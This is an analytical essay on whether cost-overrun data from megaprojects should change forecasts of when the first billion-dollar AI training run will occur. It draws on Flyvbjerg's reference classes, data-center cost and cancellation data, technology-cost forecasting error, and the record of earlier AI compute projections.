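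The original price was probably incomplete or far too low. At $7 billion for a gigawatt, it comes to $7 million per megawatt. According to Tolomia, a standard data center usually costs $10–12 million per megawatt, and some designed for AI cost $20 million or more. The later price, $16 million per megawatt, is not unusual. The average cost of a US data center also rose from $534 per square foot in the year to November 2024 to $960 in the year to November 2025, though part of that increase probably reflects a shift to denser and more expensive AI facilities.

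Even the $16 billion leaves out the computers. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk said chips and networking could add $40 billion, Planet Detroit reports. Oracle also asked for a local tax break based on a valuation of $43 billion (Michigan Public, 2026), which presumably includes computers, because the request covered personal property as well as land and buildings. *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026) reports that this valuation was nine times the one in the original request. The township capped the tax break at $4.8 billion, which *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026) calls the original project cost.

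The increase to $16 billion is therefore 60%, 129% or 233%, depending on whether the starting figure is $10 billion, $7 billion or $4.8 billion. None of these is a cost overrun in Flyvbjerg's sense, because the campus isn't due for completion until the end of 2027 and has no final cost. If the April 2026 financing counts as the decision to build, the baseline is $16 billion and there is no known overrun yet.

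Such an increase also has little effect on the cost of a training run. Suppose the building lasts 20 years and one run occupies all of it for 100 days. The run's share of the building is about $96 million at the $7 billion price and $220 million at the $16 billion price. Over the same 100 days, $40 billion of new chips and networking would lose about $3.5 billion in value at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used. The higher building price would therefore raise the run's cost by only about 3%. It would not change the forecast by Cottier and colleagues, which leaves out the building.

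### What the data on data centers record

No published dataset appears to compare estimated and final costs for data centers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not include data centers among their 23 project types and say they still need data on them.

The closest substitute comes from the US Federal Reserve. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, used records from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks American building projects from planning to completion. Dodge can update a project's value along the way, and Brandsaas and colleagues found no strong tendency for these values to rise or fall. This is only weak evidence of an average overrun near zero, because the last recorded value needn't match the final bill, and a record that nobody updates will also show no overrun. They didn't publish the size of the changes,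 so an uplift can't be calculated from the data. Half of the 1,711 projects were also worth about $10 million or less.

The data are more informative about cancellations. Developers abandoned 33% of the planned data centers, and 30% of the 169 worth more than $250 million. Brandsaas and colleagues counted a plan as abandoned if construction had not started within four years, and left out recent plans whose outcome was still unknown. The data therefore mostly cover the years before the AI boom. Developers announced about $7 billion of new plans a year from 2019 to 2022, compared with more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The abandonment rate had already varied between about 20% and 45% from year to year, and it could rise if expected profits from AI fall.

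*Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reports an Uptime Institute estimate that half of all planned data centers will either not be built or take longer than many people expect. The estimate is often repeated as a claim that half will never be built, but it counts a two-month delay the same as a cancellation. Developers did drop projects in the US state of Georgia with a combined power demand of 6 gigawatts in three months of 2025, and MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that Stargate halted planned sites in Britain and Norway.

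Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dispute a similar claim about capacity due in 2026. They argue that it includes announcements by developers who often have no financing, power connection or equipment on order. In Texas, requests to connect large electricity users had reached more than 410 gigawatts by April 2026, almost five times the state's record demand. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented ones. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells that forecast, so they are not neutral. But they are right that the cancellation rate depends on what counts as a plan, which is the reference class problem again. A forecaster needs separate rates for projects that have only been announced and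 sites where construction has started.

Delays also affect projects under construction. The developer of a New Jersey site planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months but needed ten or eleven, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate. They still consider that fast for the industry, so most of this overrun came from an unrealistic schedule. They also moved their expected start for an Oracle campus in New Mexico from 2027 to 2029 because of problems with a gas pipeline. A satellite analysis found signs of possible delay at 40% of AI data center sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, though OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule.

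Atif Ansar, who has studied megaprojects at Oxford, told Fierce Network that nine out of ten data centers finish late, by 34% on average (*Optimism could kill the data center boom*). At that rate, a two-year project takes about 32 months. The figure measures delays rather than cost overruns, and outsiders can't check it because it draws on private data from construction projects. Ansar also co-founded a company that sells software for avoiding such delays.

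Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date when the largest American AI campuses start construction, begin operating and reach one gigawatt. If the images show a finished roof but not when the computers started, Epoch AI assumes they started 150 days after the roof was finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. These dates show how fast a company built, but not whether it was late, because they don't include the original schedule. In the Federal Reserve data, a billion-dollar data center typically took about 19 months from the start of construction to completion.

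### How much the choice of class matters

The range of possible uplifts is wide. With the average overruns that Flyvbjerg and colleagues published in 2026, a billion-dollar estimate becomes:

| Reference class | Why one might choose it | Average overrun | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Identical units, useful if stopped early | 1% | $1.01 billion |
| All four modular types | Identical units, larger sample | 12% | $1.12 billion |
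| Buildings | Nearest class to a data center | 58% | $1.58 billion |
| Aerospace | Nearest class to a scientific instrument | 60% | $1.60 billion |
| IT | Computers and software | 73% | $1.73 billion |
| Nuclear power | Large, complex and expensive | 120% | $2.20 billion |

Choosing a reference class doesn't determine the uplift either. For IT projects, the uplift is 73% if based on the average overrun, but about zero if based on the median. The abandoned data center plans would correct the forecast differently, by adding a chance of about 30% that the project never happens instead of an uplift.

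Solar farms and nuclear plants are the extremes, and few people would choose either as a comparison for a training run. Without them, the uplift still ranges from 12% to 73%, and the four features don't clearly favor either end. The full range, from $1.01 billion to $2.20 billion, spans a factor of about 2.2, slightly less than one year of growth in training costs at the rate Cottier and colleagues fitted.

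## What overrun rates can correct in a growth forecast

The case for adding an uplift to the billion-dollar forecast is a short argument:

1. Large projects usually cost more than their estimates.
2. A billion-dollar training run is a large project.
3. So the largest training runs will cost more than forecast, and the first billion-dollar run will come sooner.

Overruns would bring the first billion-dollar training run sooner, because a run with a smaller planned cost would end up costing a billion dollars. With a 73% overrun, the average for IT projects, a run planned at $580 million would cost a billion, and the trend reaches $580 million about seven and a half months before it reaches a billion. In the forecast by Cottier and colleagues, this overrun would raise the cost at the start of 2027 from $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion and move the first billion-dollar run from November 2026 to about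 April 2026.

The first premise is true on average for most types of project, although more than half of IT projects stay within their estimates. The second premise is less certain, because the billion dollars in the forecast is an amortized cost. GPT-4's hardware cost 20 times as much as its training run, and at that ratio a billion-dollar run needs $20 billion of hardware. Buying and installing the hardware is a large project, but the run itself may be a few months of work on machines the developer already owns.

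Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the forecast is also the kind of estimate that large projects tend to exceed.

### A growth rate without a planner

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to the optimism or deception of the people behind a plan, but Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of finished training runs. If a developer planned a 60-day run and needed 90 days, their method counts all 90.

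Suppose every developer exceeds its planned cost by the same fraction c. Then for each run

log(actual cost) = log(planned cost) + log(1 + c)

The last term raises every point on the graph by the same amount, so the fitted line is higher but no steeper. A forecast that extends the line, or starts from the actual cost of GPT-4, already includes the usual overrun, so adding an uplift would count that overrun twice.

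Overruns can affect the growth rate only if they change over time. If the average overrun had risen steadily from zero to 50% over the eight years of data, it would have added about 5% a year to cost growth, and planned costs would have grown 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. But a forecaster who knew this would have reason to lower the forecast, because overruns can't keep rising forever.

Flyvbjerg's data on traffic forecasts are a closer comparison than his data on costs, because they concern how much people will use something rather than what a builder will spend. Across 208 rail and road projects, rail passenger numbers averaged 51% below forecast. Road traffic averaged 9.5% above forecast, with about as many forecasts too high as too low, and half were wrong by more than 20%. Flyvbjerg rejects honest forecasting error as an explanation for the rail figures but thinks it fits the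 road figures. If extrapolations of training costs err as road traffic forecasts do, they need a wider range rather than a higher central figure.

### Runs that never led to a model

Someone who favors an uplift could reply that the record of finished runs is incomplete, since developers rarely publish the cost of models they abandon. In *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*, Victor and Holmes describe a model that OpenAI started in late 2022 and had abandoned by mid-2023. OODA Loop quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI carried out at least two large training runs for its next large project, Orion, and that both produced weaker results than its researchers had hoped for.

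These cases show that the final run can cost much less than the whole effort. If every released model needed one failed attempt as expensive as its final run, the development cost per model would double. At 2.4-fold annual growth, it would reach any given level nine and a half months earlier. But the cost of the final run, which is what Cottier and colleagues forecast, would not change. They also already allowed for development cost by multiplying the final run's computation by 1.2 to 4. And if failures add the same proportion every year, they don't make development cost grow faster.

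Failed runs could still affect the date of the first billion-dollar run, because the forecast covers only publicly announced models. A developer could spend a billion dollars on a run, dislike the result and never announce it, in which case the first such run would come earlier than the public record suggests. Overrun statistics can't show how likely this is, because they also cover only finished projects.

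Optimism about AI can also bias a growth projection. Someone who expects rapid progress may choose a period of unusually fast growth or extend the trend for too long. The cost forecast would then be too high, and an uplift, which corrects for planners' underestimates, would make the error worse.

### What gives way when a run goes badly

Unlike the owner of a half-built railway, an AI developer that runs into trouble can stay on budget by accepting a smaller training run. Suppose a company plans to use a cluster for 100 days, but the chips work 20% more slowly than expected. It can stop after 100 days, on budget, with 80% of the computation done. Or it can finish the computation in 125 days and overrun its budget by about 25%.

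Orion's problems showed up mainly in its release date and name. The first training round went more slowly than planned, according to ITdaily. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024, but OpenAI released it about eight months later as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally meant it to be GPT-5.

The model OpenAI released as GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new techniques for the later stages of training, which made a smaller model more capable. Using them on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments than OpenAI had the time or computing power to run. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion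 in 2025. A forecast that applied an uplift to the cost of GPT-4.5 would therefore have got even the direction of change wrong for the next model's final run, though it might have been about right for total spending.

A developer can also spend what it planned and get a disappointing model. Meta finished training Behemoth, its largest model at the time, but delayed the release because the model performed poorly in internal tests, according to a New York Times report summarized by Analytics India Magazine. The equivalent for a railway is low passenger numbers, which Flyvbjerg would record as a benefit shortfall, not a cost overrun.

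It would be hard to calculate an overrun for Behemoth. Meta delayed the release first to June 2025 and then to the fall or later, but Fortune (2025) notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Outsiders also rarely know a run's budget. Without an original date or budget, they can't measure an overrun, which may be one reason nobody has published a reference class of training runs.

Some delays come from safety and security concerns rather than technical trouble. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up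 the trained model). Earlier that year, Sam Altman said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

More such delays may follow. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing AI development, in response to a proposal that companies agree not to take their models past set limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A company that reached such a limit might not start a larger run even if it had the money and the chips.

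Such a delay adds nothing to the run's amortized cost, and the chips may not be idle. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might use the six weeks for the later training of models it had already pretrained.

### Overruns and delays on one scale

An overrun raises the price of a given run, while a delay lowers the cost of the largest run finished by a given date. We can compare the two by converting the overrun into years of growth:

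r = ln(1 + overrun) / ln 2.4

Here r is the number of years the trend takes to rise by the same percentage as the overrun. The table converts some of Flyvbjerg's figures.

| Overrun | Where the figure comes from | Years of growth | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Average for modular projects | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 45% | Average for rail in the 2002 study | 0.42 | 5.1 |
| 62% | Uplift for bridges and tunnels at a 20% risk | 0.55 | 6.6 |
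| 73% | Average for IT | 0.63 | 7.5 |
| 120% | Average for nuclear power | 0.90 | 11 |
| 447% | Average for IT projects more than 50% over budget | 1.9 | 23 |

The results depend on the growth rate because faster growth covers a given overrun in less time. A 73% overrun equals 0.79 years of growth at 2.0-fold per year and 0.51 years at 2.9-fold.

For IT projects, the conversion also exaggerates the average shift in the date. A few projects with very large overruns raise the average overrun to 73%, but they have less influence on the date because it depends on the logarithm of the cost. On average, the 18% of IT projects with the worst overruns would move the date forward by at most 1.9 years, and the other 82% would move it back by at least 0.1 years. The average shift is therefore at most about 0.26 years, or three months, instead of the seven and a half months in the table.

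Delays work in the opposite direction. If every run finishes d years late and costs a fraction c more than planned, the largest run finished by a given date costs

planned cost for that date × (1 + c) / 2.4^d

The trend rises 140% in a year, so a one-year delay offsets a 140% overrun. Orion's eight-month delay offsets an overrun of about 80%, and Anthropic's six-week delay offsets one of about 11%.

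IT projects that exceed their budget usually also finish late, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, so a forecaster who corrects only the cost leaves out a related error. They list several older studies that measured both cost overruns and delays. Among 72 systems from 23 organizations, the average cost overrun was 67% and the average delay was 22% of the planned time. The averages were 28% and 22% in a sample of 32 systems, and 10% and 23% among 89 projects from 89 firms.

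For a project planned to take two years, the first pair of figures puts spending almost two months ahead of the trend, the second puts it two months behind, and the third more than four months behind. Whether spending is ahead or behind also depends on the planned length, because the same percentage delay adds more time to a longer project. For a one-year project, the second pair would put spending slightly ahead.

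These calculations apply to forecasts built from plans. A trend in the cost of finished runs already includes the usual delays and overruns, so a forecaster should adjust it only for a delay that is longer than usual.

### Correcting an announced plan

An uplift is appropriate when a company announces what it plans to build, by when and at what cost. Like any planner, the company has reasons to be too optimistic and, as a promoter, it may also have reason to understate the cost to investors.

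The budget must also be for the cost being forecast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That is a definite figure that OpenAI could exceed, but it covers the whole company, so even a $5 billion overrun needn't make any training run more expensive.

A hypothetical company decides in January 2027 to train a model at an amortized cost of $700 million. It allows nine months to build the cluster and three for the run, so it expects to finish in January 2028. It has fixed the size of the run and will pay whatever that size costs.

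The forecaster first corrects the cost, which rises to $784 million with a 12% uplift if the project is like Flyvbjerg's modular projects, or to $1.21 billion with a 73% uplift if it is like an IT project. The forecaster then corrects the date. Atif Ansar gave an average delay of 34% for data centers. If building the cluster takes that much longer than planned, the work finishes about three months late, in April 2028.

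In those three months the trend rises by about 25%. With the 12% uplift, the run's cost relative to the trend is therefore about 10% lower than the original plan implied, and with the 73% uplift it is about 38% higher. The choice of reference class changes both the size and the sign of the correction.

The average overrun is also the wrong figure for judging whether this run will cost more than a billion dollars. The run will cost that much only if its overrun exceeds 43%. In Flyvbjerg's data, 41% of IT projects exceeded their estimates, and 18% exceeded them by more than 50%. The chance is therefore between 18% and 41%, which makes a billion-dollar run unlikely even though the average IT overrun would put the cost at $1.21 billion.

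If the company had instead fixed the budget at $700 million, the forecaster should correct the predicted size of the run. If each unit of computation costs 73% more than planned, the budget pays for 58% of the planned computation. Forecasts of the model's capability need this correction, but cost forecasts don't, because the run still costs $700 million.

The chance of a billion-dollar run is higher if several companies have similar plans, because only one of them has to go far over budget. If five such companies each have an independent 18% chance of an overrun above 50%, the chance that at least one has such an overrun is 63%. With the 8% rate for modular projects, it is 34%. Both figures are probably too high, because companies that buy similar chips and compete for the same electricity are likely to have correlated overruns.

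## How long extrapolated growth has lasted

Cottier and colleagues assumed that the cost of the largest training runs would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. Other growth rates that were extrapolated and could later be compared with the outcome are a better reference class than railways and IT projects, whose records can't show how often that sort of assumption fails. Records of such growth rates exist for the prices of manufactured goods and for the computation used in AI, and a looser one exists for the largest projects in a few other fields.

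### How wrong extended cost trends have been

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory, solar panels and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later.

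Nagy and colleagues compared six rules for forecasting costs. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year, while under Wright's law it falls as cumulative production grows. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good because production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. Wright's law is harder to use, since a forecaster first has to predict production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law with the actual production figures, which no forecaster would have had. A rule that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that a trend will continue.

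Errors grew with the forecasting horizon. Nagy and colleagues used solar data ending in 2009 to forecast the price of solar electricity, with an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this error. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift, changing each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. A forecaster using an ordinary regression expects cost to return to the trend line after a year far above it. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. Cottier and colleagues combined the two methods by taking their growth rate from a regression but starting from GPT-4 instead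 of the fitted line.

For a growth rate estimated from m yearly changes and extended t years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

s² × (t + t²/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks.

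The data of Cottier and colleagues cover about eight years and end about four years before 2027. With m = 8, t = 4 and s = 0.5 in natural logarithms, the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 2) = 1.5. The standard deviation is 1.22, which corresponds to a factor of 3.4. The actual cost should lie within a factor of 3.4 of the forecast about two thirds of the time. For a forecast of $1.1 billion, that range is $320 million to $3.7 billion. Two thirds of the variance comes from future shocks, which the published interval for the growth rate leaves out.

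The value of 0.5 is only illustrative. The training-cost data don't provide a usable estimate of s, because the scatter of the 41 models mixes changes from year to year with differences between developers. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-changing technologies also had larger shocks, and they fitted this relationship in two ways. For a technology changing as fast as training costs, one fit gives an s of 0.46 and the other 0.69, so the factor of 3.4 becomes 3.1 or 5.4. The only technology in their data with a similar speed was DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved every year. Its s was 0.83, which would give a factor of 7.6.

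Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, each from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large, because shocks tended to be followed by more shocks in the same direction. Their correction for this raises the factor from 3.4 to 4.8.

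Even this may be too narrow for training costs. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. A forecaster in the past could not have known which trends would fail, so removing them probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Their data also describe unit prices, which depend on the work of many manufacturers, while the cost of the largest training run depends on the budgets of a few companies.

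A factor of 3.4 is a larger error than the average overrun for IT projects or nuclear plants. Costs growing 2.4-fold a year take 17 months to rise by that factor, compared with seven and a half months to rise by the average IT overrun and 11 by the average nuclear overrun. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low over horizons of up to 11 years.

### Earlier projections for AI

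OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero, the last system in the series, used 300,000 times as much computation as the first, the image-recognition program AlexNet. OpenAI gave several reasons to expect the growth to continue, including new AI chips and the money that companies could still spend. It warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, but Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

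OpenAI's trend in training computation ended almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, posted in 2021, estimated that the computation used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. It had doubled about ten times in the previous three years. Three more years of the trend would have meant about 1,500-fold growth, so the projection was too high by a factor of at least 750.

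Even this verdict depended on uncertain estimates. A commenter noted that an earlier calculation for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had given 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for the trend to have roughly continued. The post's author had calculated about 2 × 10²³, and another comment corrected that to 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 40.

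OpenAI's account of the growth suggests why it couldn't last. Until 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight chips. By 2016 the largest projects used 10 to 100, and new methods then allowed many more. A company like Google could afford to go from eight chips to hundreds, but the field could make that move only once. The series also ended with AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually large for its time and made the trend look steeper.

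This miss is a rough test of Farmer and Lafond's formula. For growth of 11.5-fold a year, their two fits give an s of about 1.0 or 1.9. With five years of data and a three-year horizon, OpenAI's error is 3.1 standard deviations under the smaller value, which would make it very unlikely, and 1.6 under the larger, which would make it only unusual. Both fits are extrapolated far beyond the growth rates in the original data, but the result favors a wide range for AI trends.

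Exponential growth continued, but at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computation for the largest language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, though data after early 2025 are limited.

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long the trend would remain affordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including experiments, at about $10 million. Allowing for cheaper hardware, he expected the cost of the largest experiment to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A private company able to spend at most $20 billion on one experiment would have to stop after about 3.5 to 4.5 years, sooner than Brockman's five. A US government willing to spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, could continue for five or six years. Much cheaper specialized chips might extend the limit to ten years.

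Carey called these figures upper bounds, and as upper bounds they were correct. They were a poor guide to when growth would slow, because developers stopped following the trend long before they ran out of money. GPT-4's training run ended in August 2022, around the time the trend would have brought a private developer to the $20 billion limit, but it cost about $40 million, one five-hundredth as much.

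In January 2022, Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation in *AI and Compute*. On the old trend, the largest run would cost as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the US GDP by June 2026. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

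They were right about that, but too pessimistic about what would come next. They expected AI to advance mainly through better algorithms and hardware, and called the difficulty of coordinating many chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The largest system they discussed used 4,480 chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 two and a half years later on somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, each more powerful.

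The dates Lohn and Musser calculated depended unusually little on their assumptions because the trend was so steep. If they had underestimated the number of chips by a factor of ten, the limit would have moved by only a year. Costs now grow 2.4-fold a year, so the same error would move the limit by 2.6 years. This makes it harder to say when the current trend must end than it was for the old one.

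In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published that September, Dario Amodei said the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several developers to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and models costing several billion, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. In April 2024, he said models costing close to $1 billion were already in training, The Decoder reports.

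GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, is the best-documented test. Epoch AI estimates that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour to rent. With the number of chips given above, the middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. The low ends of both ranges give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Amodei's figure for 2024 was therefore probably two or three times too high, a fairly small error for such a loose statement.

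Amodei's figure for 2025 was much further off. GPT-5 probably took less computation than GPT-4.5, and a $10 billion run would have cost more than the roughly $9 billion OpenAI was on course to spend on all its research and development computing that year. His figure would have been nearly right for a company's total spending on such computing, but he was talking about individual models.

OpenAI and Amodei expected roughly tenfold growth a year, which was too high, while Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown and underestimated what followed. Four projections are a small sample, and three concern the same trend. They don't support raising the billion-dollar forecast the way an uplift would. If anything, the two overestimates are a reason for caution about growth much faster than 2.4-fold.

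### Growth in the cost of other large projects

In several other fields, each record-setting project cost far more than the last. The table gives rough growth rates, not adjusted for inflation.

| Largest projects | Period | Growth per year | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerators | 1954–1993 | About 20% | Congress cancelled the largest one |
| Chip factories | 1966–1995 | About 17% | Growth slowed to about 10% |
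| NASA's annual budget | 1960–1966 | More than 50% | Congress cut the budget |
| AI training runs | 2016–2023 | About 140% | Still growing |

Particle accelerators smash particles together at high speed, and reaching higher energies generally meant building a bigger machine. The Bevatron in California cost about $10 million in 1954. The main accelerator at Fermilab, near Chicago, cost about $250 million in 1972. The next big step in the United States was to be the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, estimated at $4.4 billion in 1987. By 1993 the estimate had risen to about $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project after spending some $2 billion. European governments opened the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, and reusing an existing tunnel helped keep its cost to roughly $5 billion.

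The Texas collider's rising cost estimate contributed to its cancellation, along with the federal deficit and the end of the Cold War. The overrun therefore helped end the growth in accelerator costs. Similarly, an AI company might find that its planned run would cost twice as much as expected and decide not to train the model. In that case, adding an uplift would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

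By contrast, the cost of a new chip factory kept growing for decades, from about $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995. People in the industry called the pattern Rock's law, under which the cost doubles every four years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC spent about $20 billion on the factory where it began mass production of a new generation of chips in 2022. Growth had slowed by then, but it continued because customers kept paying for better chips. Most manufacturers stopped making the most advanced chips, leaving only TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

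Only NASA's budget grew at anything like the pace of training costs, and it did so for six years. Carey puts its peak at about 0.5% of US GDP. Spending fell before the first Moon landing, once the government had paid for most of the equipment for the landings. Training costs have been able to grow much faster and for longer because they started so low. The most expensive run of 2017 cost less than a million dollars.

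These cases are a reason to consider how much money a trend requires, as well as how many years it has lasted. A billion dollars is well below the cost at which particle accelerators and chip factories ran into trouble. But the hardware for a billion-dollar run would cost about $20 billion, as much as TSMC's factory. Companies have already committed more than that to single AI campuses, which they can also use to serve customers, so the sum alone is unlikely to stop them.

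### How long a run can usefully last

A developer can raise the cost of a run by using more chips or by running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the largest language models' training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. This growth can't continue for long, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on that date achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to

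L × e^(−gL)

A longer run has more time but has to start with older technology. The best length is L = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and the computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

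Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this ceiling in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval is wide partly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The best length for a run is under six months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, and about a year if they improve only twofold. The model also assumes that a run keeps using the technology it started with, although Epoch AI thinks a developer could add new chips partway through.

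Longer runs account for a good part of the growth in cost. If runs stopped getting longer but the number of chips kept growing at the same pace, training costs would grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.4 divided by 1.4) instead of 2.4-fold. This makes little difference for the start of 2027. Even if the ceiling had taken effect in August 2025, the earliest date in the interval, the largest run would cost only about 38% less than the trend implies. The effect is much bigger over longer horizons, unless developers make up for it by buying chips faster.

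### The supply of chips and money

The leading AI companies could grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably still used less than half. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total grew threefold in 2025.

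A company can't outgrow its suppliers forever. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. From then on, they can grow only about as fast as the total. For them to keep growing fourfold, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and the largest cloud companies were increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Epoch AI thinks faster growth from that level is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy.

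None of this is likely to limit the largest run by 2027, because a single run uses only part of a company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 400,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024. GPT-4.5 used between 10% and 25% of that. A company in this position could make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, if it were willing to use the ones that serve its customers and run its other research.

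Scarce chips can also make a run more expensive. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so the same run costs about 30% more at rental prices. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, that increase brings a billion-dollar run about three and a half months closer. The amortized cost, which is based on the hardware's purchase price, rises only if chip sellers raise their prices too.

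For now, money also seems sufficient for a billion-dollar training run. 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenAI预计到2030年底累计消耗近2800亿美元资金* (2026), a Chinese business news roundup, reports that OpenAI expects to use up nearly $280 billion in cash by the end of 2030 and that Anthropic's annualized revenue should exceed $100 billion in 2026.

It is much less clear that anyone could follow the trend to 2030. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $15 billion at the start of 2030. OpenAI's final runs made up about a tenth of its spending on research and development computing in 2024. At the same proportion, a $15 billion run would imply about $150 billion of such spending in one year, more than half of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in total by then. The company would need far higher revenue or would have to put a larger share of its computing into the final run. An earlier Epoch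 AI projection reached $140 billion for the most expensive model by 2030. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024).

### What better algorithms do to spending

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If algorithms and chips improve at Epoch AI's rates, training a model of fixed ability costs about a quarter as much after one year. A developer could therefore train much better models every year without raising its budget, which reduces its need to spend more. GPT-5's smaller training run is one example, and the relatively small runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models may be another.

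But better algorithms can also make large runs more attractive. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or not at all in small runs and more as runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. With such an algorithm, a company gets more from each extra dollar spent on a large run than it did before, which is a reason to spend more.

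The historical record doesn't show which effect is stronger. Algorithms improved while training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, so the savings didn't stop developers from spending more. That may be because larger runs kept being worth the money, or because budgets were so small that saving money hardly mattered. Savings matter more when the hardware for a single run costs billions.

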